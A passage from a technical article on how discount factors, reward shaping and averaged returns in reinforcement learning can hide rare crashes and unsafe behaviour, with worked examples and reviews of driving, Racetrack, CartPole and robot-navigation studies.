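with an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)². As γ approaches 1, the success probability dominates and the length only breaks ties. If γ is too low, a shorter but less successful policy can win. In a case of their three-policy example, one policy always succeeds and takes 3 or 4 steps with equal probability, while another takes 2 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The second has the higher discounted return for any γ below about 0.93.

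They applied this to language models that solve maths problems, treating each token (a short piece of text) of the reasoning as a step. Discounting the reward for correct answers made responses substantially shorter, while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. For Racetrack, though, the approximation's error bound can be large. With episodes of up to 100 steps, as in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the bound is 0.49 at γ = 0.99, about half the range of a probability, and 0.005 at γ = 0.999.

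David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one with the highest discounted return for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) retraces the argument. For a fixed policy and start state, the discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions are either identical or cross finitely many times. A finite model also has finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking from a given start state stops changing once γ passes some value below 1.

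If the only rewards are a for reaching the goal and −b for crashing, every policy's discounted return approaches its undiscounted return as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell-optimal car therefore maximises a times the goal probability minus b times the crash probability. Raising γ towards 1 removes the effect of delay, but one success still offsets two crashes if the rewards are +100 and −50.

As the discount factor rises toward 1, the best policy can change several times before the last crossing. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) divides the range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that two policies can alternate in rank any number of times. A policy that is best at both 0.9 and 0.99 may therefore not be best at 0.999.

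The Blackwell discount factor is the smallest value above which every policy with the highest discounted return is Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one example, three actions have returns of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² at discount factor γ. The first action is optimal up to 0.25, has a lower return than the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and is optimal again from 0.5 onward. At exactly 0.75, the third action ties with it. Solving the problem at 0.75 could therefore yield the third action, which is worse than the first at every higher discount factor.

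### Why the guaranteed bound is hard to use

To choose γ safely in advance, a designer needs a bound that depends only on the size of the model and the numbers in it. Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain one from a theorem about how close together two roots of a polynomial can lie. Suppose a model has S states, all its probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator m, and the numerators of the rewards are at most r in size. It is then enough that

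1 − γ ≤ 1 / (2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N), where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2 · S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S.

For a model with ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of +2 and −1, this requires 1 − γ to be about 10⁻⁵⁵⁹. The largest number below 1 that double-precision arithmetic can represent is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) greatly improves on this, allowing 1 − γ to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for the same ten-state model. But the allowed value still shrinks exponentially with the number of states. It is about 10⁻¹²⁹ for 100 states, and a Racetrack map has millions of states.

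A better proof could not remove this exponential shrinkage, because some models need a discount factor that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one where the agent can either do nothing for a reward of 0 or accept a negative reward for a small chance of a permanent positive one. In a ten-state version, each try gives a reward of −3, and the agent must succeed at nine steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Doing nothing is optimal until 1 − γ falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The waiting example of Alur and colleagues shows the same difficulty with a single reward at the goal.

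Most tasks are probably much easier than these constructions. The slow and fast policies needed a discount factor γ of only 0.995. But finding the true threshold for a particular task requires knowing its transition probabilities, and setting γ closer to 1 to be safe takes much more computation. Allamigeon and colleagues note that for some methods that learn without a model, the known guarantees on computation grow with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply such a guarantee by 1,000.

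### The best policy and the rest of the ranking

Blackwell optimality concerns the best policy, and a trained network is rarely that good. Two discount factors can give the same best policy but rank the others differently. If we add a perfect policy that always reaches the goal at step 31, it has a higher return than the slow and fast policies at every discount factor γ above 0. Yet the slow and fast policies still swap places at γ = 0.82 and γ = 0.995. If training never finds the perfect policy, someone who keeps the network with the highest discounted return at γ = 0.99 will keep the fast one.

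Grand-Clément and Petrik compare every pair of deterministic policies, so a discount factor that meets their bound fixes the whole ranking from each start state. Allamigeon and colleagues get a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough to identify the best policy, because a suboptimal policy can always be improved by changing its action in one state. But it doesn't guarantee the ranking of two imperfect networks that choose different actions in thousands of states.

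An optimal policy is the best from every start state, but one imperfect policy may be better than another from some start states and worse from others. Their ranking then depends on the start distribution as well as on γ.

When episodes have a step limit, a simple bound covers imperfect policies. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, and no run lasts longer than H steps. Discounting then multiplies each success by a factor between γ^(H−1) and 1, so a policy with goal probability g₁ has a higher discounted return than one with goal probability g₂ whenever γ^(H−1) · g₁ > g₂. For H = 100 and γ = 0.99, γ^(H−1) is 0.37, so two policies are certain to keep their order only if one's goal probability is less than about 37% of the other's. At γ = 0.9999 the factor is 0.99, and a relative difference of 1% in goal probability is enough. A similar calculation for rewards of +100 at the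 goal and −50 for a crash, with the same step limit and γ = 0.9999, shows that any two policies keep their order if their undiscounted returns differ by more than 1.5 points.

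## How reward shaping hides rare unsafe behaviour

Learning can be slow when a policy is rewarded only for reaching the goal and penalised only for crashing, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way for progress, speed or keeping to the lane, a practice called reward shaping. One form of shaping provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Much of the shaping in published driving research has no such proof, and it can give one policy a higher return than another even if the first crashes ten times as often.

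### Shaping that keeps the ranking

The standard safe method comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a rough score of how promising each state is. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a track is 50 cells long and Φ is the number of cells the car has covered. With γ = 0.99, a move from cell 10 to cell 13 earns 0.99 · 13 − 10 = 2.87 extra points, and a move back from 13 to 10 loses 3.1 points.

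If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of its extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so these terms cancel. If Φ is 0 in every terminal state, the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), is 0 when the run ends. In a run that never ends, it shrinks to 0 as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy has no influence on the start state. From a fixed start state, every policy's expected discounted return therefore changes by the same constant, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including the suboptimal ones.

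On the 50-cell track, the constant is 0. The car collects points as it advances and loses them all on its last step, whether that step ends at the goal or in a wall. Potential-based shaping therefore hides no crashes beyond those the original reward already hides. If a reckless policy ranks highest under the original reward and discount factor, it also ranks highest under the shaped reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

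The constant is the same for two policies only if they start in the same places. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two policies have different start distributions, some potential reverses their ranking by expected return. On the 50-cell track, a policy tested from random cells loses an average of 25 points relative to one tested from the start line, because its average starting potential is 25.

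The potential may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential as training proceeds, relying on an earlier proof by Devlin and Kudenko that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But each revision can change Φ(s₀), so shaped returns may rise even if the policy has not improved.

### Leftover potential and mismatched sums

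The guarantee fails if the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is not zero. This happens when the code gives a crashed car the potential of the cell where it crashed, or when a step limit ends the run in an ordinary state. The table shows the effect on the 50-cell track, with +100 for the goal, −50 for a crash and γ = 0.99.

| Run | Return with final potential 0 | Return with final potential left in |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at step 40 | 67.6 | 101.0 |
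| Crash at step 30, 40 cells along | −37.4 | −7.8 |
| Circling 45 cells along until the limit of 100 steps | 0 | 16.5 |
| Parked at the start | 0 | 0 |

The leftover potential cancels most of the crash penalty. For a car that either succeeds or crashes as in the table, the indifference point falls from 0.36 to 0.07. A car that circles near the finish now also scores higher than a parked car, although neither reaches it.

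Setting the potential to 0 on the last step of every run restores the guarantee, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for episodes that end at a time limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only original reward is at the goal, a final potential of 0 gives the same return to every finite run that misses the goal, so a car that almost arrived gets the same return as one that never set off. Its method keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, but gives up the guarantee.

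A third error arises when someone trains with discounting but reports the plain sum of the shaped rewards. The potentials in the middle of the run no longer cancel, and each leaves a remainder of −(1 − γ)Φ(s). Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.99. A car parked 50 cells away earns 0.99 · (−50) + 50 = 0.5 points at every step, so its undiscounted total grows while it stays there. With discounting, the same rewards can never add up to more than 50. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by explaining that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and that looping gives no advantage only in their discounted sum.

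### Two policies under a progress reward

Many driving rewards give points for progress and never take them back. In an invented example, a car earns 1 point per metre and −100 for a crash, and an episode lasts as long as a typical car needs to drive 1,000 m. Policy C (unrelated to the C of the previous section) covers 1,000 m and crashes in one episode out of 1,000. Policy D drives a little faster, covers 1,015 m and crashes in one episode out of 100. Every crash happens halfway and ends the episode. The expected undiscounted returns are

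C: 0.999 · 1,000 + 0.001 · (500 − 100) = 999.4

D: 0.99 · 1,015 + 0.01 · (507.5 − 100) ≈ 1,008.9.

D has a higher mean return than C, although it crashes ten times as often. Each crash lowers an episode's return by about 608 points, mostly because D stops covering distance. But D crashes in only 1% of its episodes, so crashes lower its mean return by about 6 points, while its extra speed adds 15. C would have the higher mean return only if the crash penalty were above about 1,158.

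A small test can also miss D's crashes. Suppose that traffic makes the distance vary between crash-free episodes with a standard deviation of 50. The mean of 100 such episodes has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 5, which is nearly as large as the 6 points that D loses to crashes. In 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of samples of 100 episodes, D doesn't crash at all, so its mean is near 1,015 and its standard deviation is near 50, compared with a true standard deviation of about 78 when crashes are included. In the other 63% of samples, counting crashes would reveal at least one, but the effect of one crash on the mean return looks like ordinary noise.

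A reward for progress counts as shaping if nobody wants the distance for its own sake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both make the same average progress, but the first has a goal probability of 0 and the second has 0.5. The researchers say they would choose the second car for their own commutes.

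### Shaping in published driving research

Knox and colleagues reviewed the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They were confident that 13 used shaping and considered two more arguable. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the lane centre, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. Each of these is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

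The researchers worked out the full reward for ten of the publications, usually by writing to the authors. Eight of the ten used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

Knox and colleagues then tested the rewards on three imagined trips. In the success trip, the car reaches its destination; in the crash trip, it drives just as well but crashes halfway; and in the idle trip, it stays parked. Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. They could estimate undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards, since crashes appeared impossible in the tenth task. Under seven of those nine rewards, the crash trip had a higher return than the idle trip. The table includes six of the nine.

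| Driving task | Crash halfway | Idle | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward is close to the invented reward for C and D. It gives 1 point per metre, and the crash itself subtracts about 2 points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane. The racing game is a special case because real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

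Only the intersection and crowd rewards rank the three trips correctly. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point p between driving and staying parked. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives a distance per crash. At the intersection p is 0.835, which means about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is only about 20 m long, so the distance is 0.11 km per crash. In the crowd p is 0.962, and the distance is 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd task, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The published p and distance both follow from the value in the table.)

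The researchers compared these distances with police-reported crashes of American drivers. Their least safe group was drunk drivers aged 16 to 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. Even under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would be worthwhile for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often per kilometre as this group. That ratio implies that the drunk teenagers crash roughly once every 2,000 km.

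The comparison is rough, because Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route where a publication gave too little information, and police reports leave out many minor crashes. But such errors would have to be enormous to close a 2,000-fold gap. A stronger objection is that the success trip has the highest return under all nine rewards, so a policy that could always drive safely would gain nothing by crashing. But trained policies are imperfect, so the reward determines how much risk is worth taking. Under the CARLA reward, one extra crash in every 100 trips lowers the mean return by only 5 points out of about 1,000.

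### Comparing a reward with a task metric or a human ranking

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car behaved well. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent has to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The number of steps without hunger is the task metric, the measure of what the designer actually wants.

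Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each designed a reward by assigning points to the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward did not maximize the task metric in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants scored each state by how good it seemed, and only 30% mentioned how the points would add up over an episode. Nearly all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric.

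Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric. They repeated this with different discount factors and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a tau of only 0.07. A reward that produces good policies in one setting may therefore produce bad ones in another, so past success with a shaped reward is weak evidence that its returns measure performance on the task.

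Driving has no agreed task metric, but people can often say which of two outcomes is better. Muslimani and colleagues use such judgments in their trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how far a reward and discount factor rank outcomes as a person does. If P pairs of outcomes have the same order in both rankings and Q pairs have opposite orders, then without ties the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

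The full version of the coefficient, a form of Kendall's tau, also adjusts for ties. In the paper's example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4, so it ranks above parking, though a person would probably rather park. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

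The score depends heavily on which outcomes people rank. Without the gamble, the three remaining outcomes are in the right order and the coefficient is 1, although the reward still favours taking a 10% risk of crashing. To reveal the problem with C and D, a person would therefore have to compare a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 100, rather than look at single drives. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a mistake about crashes counts the same as one about comfort.

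Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see a ranking of 12 runs, which they believed came from an expert but actually came from the task metric. Participants chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. The study shows that the coefficient helps when an accurate ranking is available, but it didn't test whether people can produce one for rare crashes. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the coefficient's use from choosing between rewards to tuning and learning them.

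### Simpler driving rewards

Another approach is to remove most of the shaping. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in CARLA with a reward based on route completion. At each step, the car receives the percentage of the route it has just covered, multiplied by factors below 1 if it is speeding or breaking other soft rules. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. The total can never exceed 100, so the car cannot exploit the reward by collecting points indefinitely.

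The reward used to train Roach, a driving agent, adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Some cars trained with this reward in the CARLA simulator learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stopped car gets the full speed term at every step. Red phases in CARLA are long, so the car can collect more reward by waiting through the green light for the next red one.

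Which reward worked better depended on the batch size, the number of driving samples used in each network update. The driving score below is route completion reduced by a penalty for each violation.

| Batch size | Roach reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With the larger batch, training on the Roach reward got stuck in a policy that stood still on many routes. The policy trained on the simple reward kept improving with scale and reached a score of 64 after 300 million samples. The benchmark's figure for collisions with pedestrians was 0.01 for this final model and 0.45 for Roach. For collisions with vehicles, it was 0.36 for the final model and 2.42 for Roach. The final model was also trained on about 30 times as much data and with different settings, so the simple reward can't account for all of the difference.

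The simple reward ranks C and D correctly if both complete the same route. Extra speed earns no extra points, so without discounting their expected returns are 99.95 and 99.49. But a gap of less than half a point is easy to miss in a small sample. Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the discount factor to encourage speed, which restores some of the faster policy's advantage.

The simple reward also fails the test with the three trips. A car that crashes halfway gets a return of 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car gets 0. The researchers kept the crash penalty small so that an untrained car would not lose points for starting to drive. Their reward removes loopholes such as waiting at green lights, but the small crash penalty is still a choice made to help training.

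### Shaping in training and measuring something else

The main argument for shaping is that many policies never learn the task without it. The results at batch size 256 support this, since the shaped reward did much better than the simple one. Even the simple reward needed an addition in nuPlan, a simulator that replays real traffic. Each nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and a car that had finished could earn no further reward. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a small bonus for every moment without a serious violation.

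A realistic crash penalty can stop an unskilled car from driving at all, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The shaping then ends, and the optimal policy is again the one the designer wants. The designer could also keep the shaped reward throughout training and judge the finished policy by its probabilities of reaching the goal and of crashing.

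The shaped return is still useful for finding out why a policy fails. If a car crashes often, a high return suggests that the reward encouraged the crashes, while a low return suggests that training failed to maximise the reward. Five of the eight publications with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely reported other performance measures but no returns, so their readers can't tell which explanation applies.

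Separate evaluation can reveal D's crashes, but training still optimizes the progress reward, so a learning algorithm that works well will move from C towards D. People who want C have to save it before training moves past it, or change the reward and train again.

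## Experiments in which return and measured safety disagree

A policy's mean return is usually averaged over many start states, so it can rise during training while the policy gets worse from some of them. Several research groups have tested trained policies separately from each start state, or searched for the worst one, and found weaknesses that the mean did not show. Fewer of their experiments include a policy with higher return but lower safety than another.

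### How a mean hides a bad region

In an invented example, 90% of a track's start cells lie in an easy region and 10% in a hard one. Further training changes the goal probabilities as follows.

| | Easy region | Hard region | Mean over all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Later policy | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 |

If every run that doesn't reach the goal crashes, the mean undiscounted return under the usual rewards of +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing rises from 83.5 to 84.25. But a car that starts in the hard region now crashes three times as often.

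If a share w of the start states loses d in goal probability, the mean still rises as long as the other states gain more than wd/(1 − w) on average. Here the threshold is 0.1 · 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.044. The drop is not visible in either the mean goal probability or the mean return, so replacing one mean with the other does not help. It becomes visible only when either measure is computed for separate regions.

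Discounting makes the problem with return worse, because it gives less weight to cells far from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, crashing instead of succeeding lowers the return by 137 points at step 10 and by 101 points at step 40. Suppose runs from the easy region end at step 10, runs from the hard region end at step 40, and the goal probability in the easy region rises only to 0.94. The mean goal probability then falls from 0.89 to 0.886, while the mean discounted return rises by about 0.9 points.

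The weights come from the start distribution. If the real car always starts in the hard region, its goal probability is 0.40, regardless of the good results elsewhere.

### Crash probabilities across a Racetrack map

Gros and colleagues took the network with the highest return on each of three Racetrack maps and used deep statistical model checking to estimate its crash probability from every free cell. The car started at rest, its acceleration failed with probability 0.2, and each estimate had an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. On the smallest map, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two, Barto-big and Ring, they were above 0.5 over large parts of the track and generally grew with the distance to the goal.

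This is hard to detect from the reward, because a car that finishes 40% of its runs and crashes in the rest still has a finish rate above the undiscounted indifference point of 1/3.

A hard map can also cause a high crash probability. To separate the two causes, Gros and colleagues used exact model checking to compute the best achievable goal probability on Barto-big with a more slippery road, where acceleration fails half the time. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short of it elsewhere. Some of that gap may come from the difference in slipperiness, because the network was trained with a failure probability of 0.2.

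The clearest conflict appeared between two stages of the same training run on Barto-big. Between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes, the return rose slightly to its highest value, and the overall goal probability rose too. But in an area near the start of the map, the goal probability fell below 0.25. Choosing the network with the highest return would therefore have kept this fault.

The reversal is local, as in the two-region example, and would matter most for a car that starts in that area. The test covered cars at rest, so a car passing through could have better or worse chances there. The rise in return is weak evidence of overall improvement because it comes from the training curve, not from a fixed policy. The rise in overall goal probability is better evidence because it comes from testing the finished networks.

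On the Ring map, Gros and colleagues compared training from the start line with training from random cells. The car that trained from the start line happened to find its first route to the goal through the bottom of the ring. Learning then strongly favoured that route, and the car never learned to drive the top part of the track. The learning curve didn't show this because it averaged only over episodes that began on the start line. It may have been a fair measure for a car that always starts there, but it didn't cover how the car would do if it had to start from the top.

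Returns from the two kinds of training are also not comparable. Random starts are often close to the goal, so those episodes are shorter and discounting reduces their returns less. For this reason, Gros and colleagues warn against comparing the final heights of the two training curves.

Random starts made training more reliable on these maps. In one comparison, the car trained from the start line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, while the car trained from random starts reached it almost at once. So the best start distribution for training may differ from the one that describes the car's real use, and an evaluation can use the second even if training used the first.

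### Similar averages and different dead ends

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* makes several comparisons between policies with similar averages. Its method pauses training every 10,000 episodes, tests the policy from each cell, and gives more weight in later training to the cells from which the policy performs poorly. One version starts more episodes from those cells, and another replays more stored experience from episodes that began there.

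The hardest of its Racetrack maps is the Maze, which has dead-end streets. A car that starts in one has to drive away from the goal before it can head towards it. With dueling DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, the ordinary policy and the two policies trained with evaluation stages had roughly the same mean return over the whole map, but the latter two had a clearly higher return in the dead ends. When the researchers repeated the experiment with goal probability as the test, they again found similar averages over the map and clear differences in the dead ends.

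On MiniGrid, the grid with moving obstacles, one policy trained with evaluation stages had a slightly lower mean goal probability over the whole grid than the ordinary dueling DQN policy, but the researchers report a higher mean in the selected difficult regions, which are the narrow passages and the cells farthest from the goal. Both averages are of goal probability, so the reward cannot explain the difference. Which policy is better depends on how much the difficult cells matter.

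The paper also compares the measures cell by cell for one Racetrack policy. Return and goal probability were correlated, even though crashes weigh less in the return. Looking at cells separately therefore mattered more for finding the weak parts of this map than choosing the right measure. The comparison is by eye, from two heat maps with different scales, so it does not show how often the measures would rank a pair of cells differently.

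Results in deep reinforcement learning vary with the random seed. The researchers trained each method several times and reported the best result, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve. A typical training run could give a different ranking, and the difference in the dead ends could be smaller or larger.

### CartPole trees with near-perfect returns

In CartPole, a standard test problem, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The policy's inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It receives 1 point per step, up to 500, until the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. There is no noise, so the start state determines the whole run. Unlike the Racetrack reward, this one has no goal bonus that could make up for a failure.

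König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, trained 53 decision-tree policies for this task. Such policies choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the angle below 0.02?". They selected six with a mean return of at least 490 over 30 episodes and tried to prove that each stays safe for 200 steps from every possible start state. None passed, and for one the proof reached only 27 steps.

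The proof follows sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Begin with a box that contains every start state, with each of the four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. Cut the box wherever the tree changes its action, so that each piece has a single action.
3. Move each piece forward by one step and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Repeat until a box touches an unsafe state or the step limit is reached.

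If no box ever touches an unsafe state, the policy is safe from every start state, including any that a random test would miss. But the method gives no probabilities, so a policy that fails from half its start states and one that fails from a single point both count as unproven.

The method can also raise false alarms. A moved piece is usually not an exact box, so the box around it contains some states that no run can reach. This excess is small in a single step, with a median of at most 0.02% of the box's width. But it accumulates when a box slightly overlaps a boundary in the tree, because the overlapping part becomes an extra piece with a different action, even if no run can reach the states in it. To check how much this matters, König and colleagues divided the part of the start box that led to the first alarm into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box stayed safe past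 the step at which the alarm occurred. The figure of 27 steps is therefore a minimum, and the policy may be safe for much longer. In some cases the verifier ran out of memory before it could finish the proof or raise an alarm.

To find real failures, König and colleagues simulated runs from large samples of start states. They found violations within 200 steps for two of the six policies, the trees d3 and d10, which are named for their depths. The other four have no known violation and could be safe.

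The policy d10 failed from 12 of 100 million sampled start states, an estimated unsafe probability of about 0.00000012. These failures lower the mean return by less than 0.0001 points. König and colleagues conclude that return is a poor proxy for safety, but for d10, return and unsafe probability both indicate that the policy almost never fails. It still doesn't meet the much stricter requirement that it never fail from any start state. Whether this failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the system will run and how serious a failure would be.

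The return does hide larger differences when the failures come at different times. Suppose a policy fails at step 27 in 2% of its episodes and otherwise reaches 500. Its mean return is about 490.5. Another policy that always fails at step 490 has almost the same return, but its unsafe probability within 200 steps is 0, compared with 0.02 for the first. (Both policies are invented.)

### A reversal after fine-tuning

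König and colleagues also used the alarms to improve policies. They traced each alarm back ten steps and started half of the new training episodes from the states they found there. For comparison, they trained the same policies with ordinary start states only. They ran each method 48 times on CartPole.

| Policies | Mean return | Mean number of steps proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 496 | 63.8 |
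| After training from ordinary start states | 477 | at least 85.2 |
| After training from states that led to alarms | 423 | at least 92.7 |

The three groups rank in opposite orders in the two columns. This is the most direct reversal in these experiments, but the setup of the comparison accounts for some of it. A newly trained policy replaced the old one only if its proof was at least as long, so the number of proven steps could not fall, but the return could. The new training episodes also ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. König and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the lower returns, since training did not reward a policy for balancing longer than 200 steps. The order might be different if the return also stopped at 200.

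A minority of very poor policies also lowers the mean returns. The median returns were much closer than the means, at 492 for training from alarm states and 500 for ordinary training. The difference in proven steps is uncertain as well, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with alarm states and 26 of the 48 ordinary runs. König and colleagues also compared runs in pairs with the same starting policy and seed. Training from alarm states gave a longer proof in 14 pairs and a shorter one in 2, while the other 32 pairs were equal or could not be ranked.

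The same method improved both return and safety on MountainCarContinuous, where an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. At first, the policies had a mean return of 84 and provably reached the goal within 200 steps from 56% of the start regions on average. After training from the regions without a proof, the mean return was 92 and the proof covered every start state in 53 of 60 runs. Ordinary training reached the same mean return, but only 46 runs had a full proof. False alarms had little effect on these results, because 98.6% of the unproven regions in a separate check contained a real run that missed the goal.

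### Robots with high success rates

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, tracked safety during training. In one task, a network steered a small wheeled robot to a target using distance sensors and no map. They specified two rules for the robot. Under the first, if an obstacle is too close on the left and another is in front, the robot should turn right wherever the target is. The second swaps left and right. Their safe rate is the share of sensor readings in these situations for which the network obeys the relevant rule.

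Early in training the safe rate was high, because the robot tended to stand still or stay near its starting point. Later it rose and fell with the success rate. Around training epoch 25,000, it dropped while the success rate stayed high, because the network was exploring shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. A similar divergence appeared with a robot arm that had to reach a target without turning its joints past their limits. In CartPole, however, the safe rate followed the reward.

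Corsi and colleagues point out that the safe rate is not the probability of a collision. It gives every sensor reading in a situation the same weight, however often the robot encounters it. If the network breaks the rule for 5% of the readings, the robot could be very safe if those readings almost never occur, or dangerous if every narrow corridor produces them. Their method also samples readings from each small region, so it can miss a violation between the samples. On a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, the method's safe rates were within 1 percentage point of a formal verifier's, and it was more than five times as fast.

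If a collision ends a run, a high success rate means that few runs in the training arena ended in one. The lower safe rate may therefore reflect situations that were rare there. Those situations could be common in a different building, so they are worth measuring, but the experiment doesn't show how many more collisions would result.

Verification can also help to choose between policies that look equally good. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained controllers for the same kind of robot with three learning algorithms and kept 780 that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. On that measure there was no clear reason to prefer one over another. The researchers then used a neural network verifier to search for two kinds of fault:

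- **Avoidable collisions.** The robot faces an obstacle and could turn away, but drives forward.
- **Endless loops.** The robot keeps turning left and right on the spot and never reaches the target.

For each fault, the verifier either produces sensor readings that trigger it or proves that none exist. The verifier can detect the first fault from a single decision, because this robot turns on the spot and can collide only by moving forward. In one loop, the robot turned back and forth forever in open space. When an obstacle was added 30 degrees to its left, the sensor readings changed and the robot drove to the target.

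The success rate does not distinguish collisions from getting stuck. Of two controllers that succeed in 96% of runs, one might collide in all the others while the other only gets stuck. The training reward did distinguish them, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.001 for each step, so turning on the spot for 1,000 steps lowered the return as much as one collision. But when both kinds of failure are rare, the mean return gives little indication of which kind a controller has.

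As in CartPole, the verifier shows that a bad input exists, but not how often the robot will meet it. Amir and colleagues treated every combination of sensor readings as possible, reasoning that a robot without a map could encounter any arrangement of obstacles. They then ran policies on a real robot and confirmed that those the verifier had rejected behaved badly. These runs make it unlikely that the faults were only artefacts of the method, but they do not establish how common the faults are.

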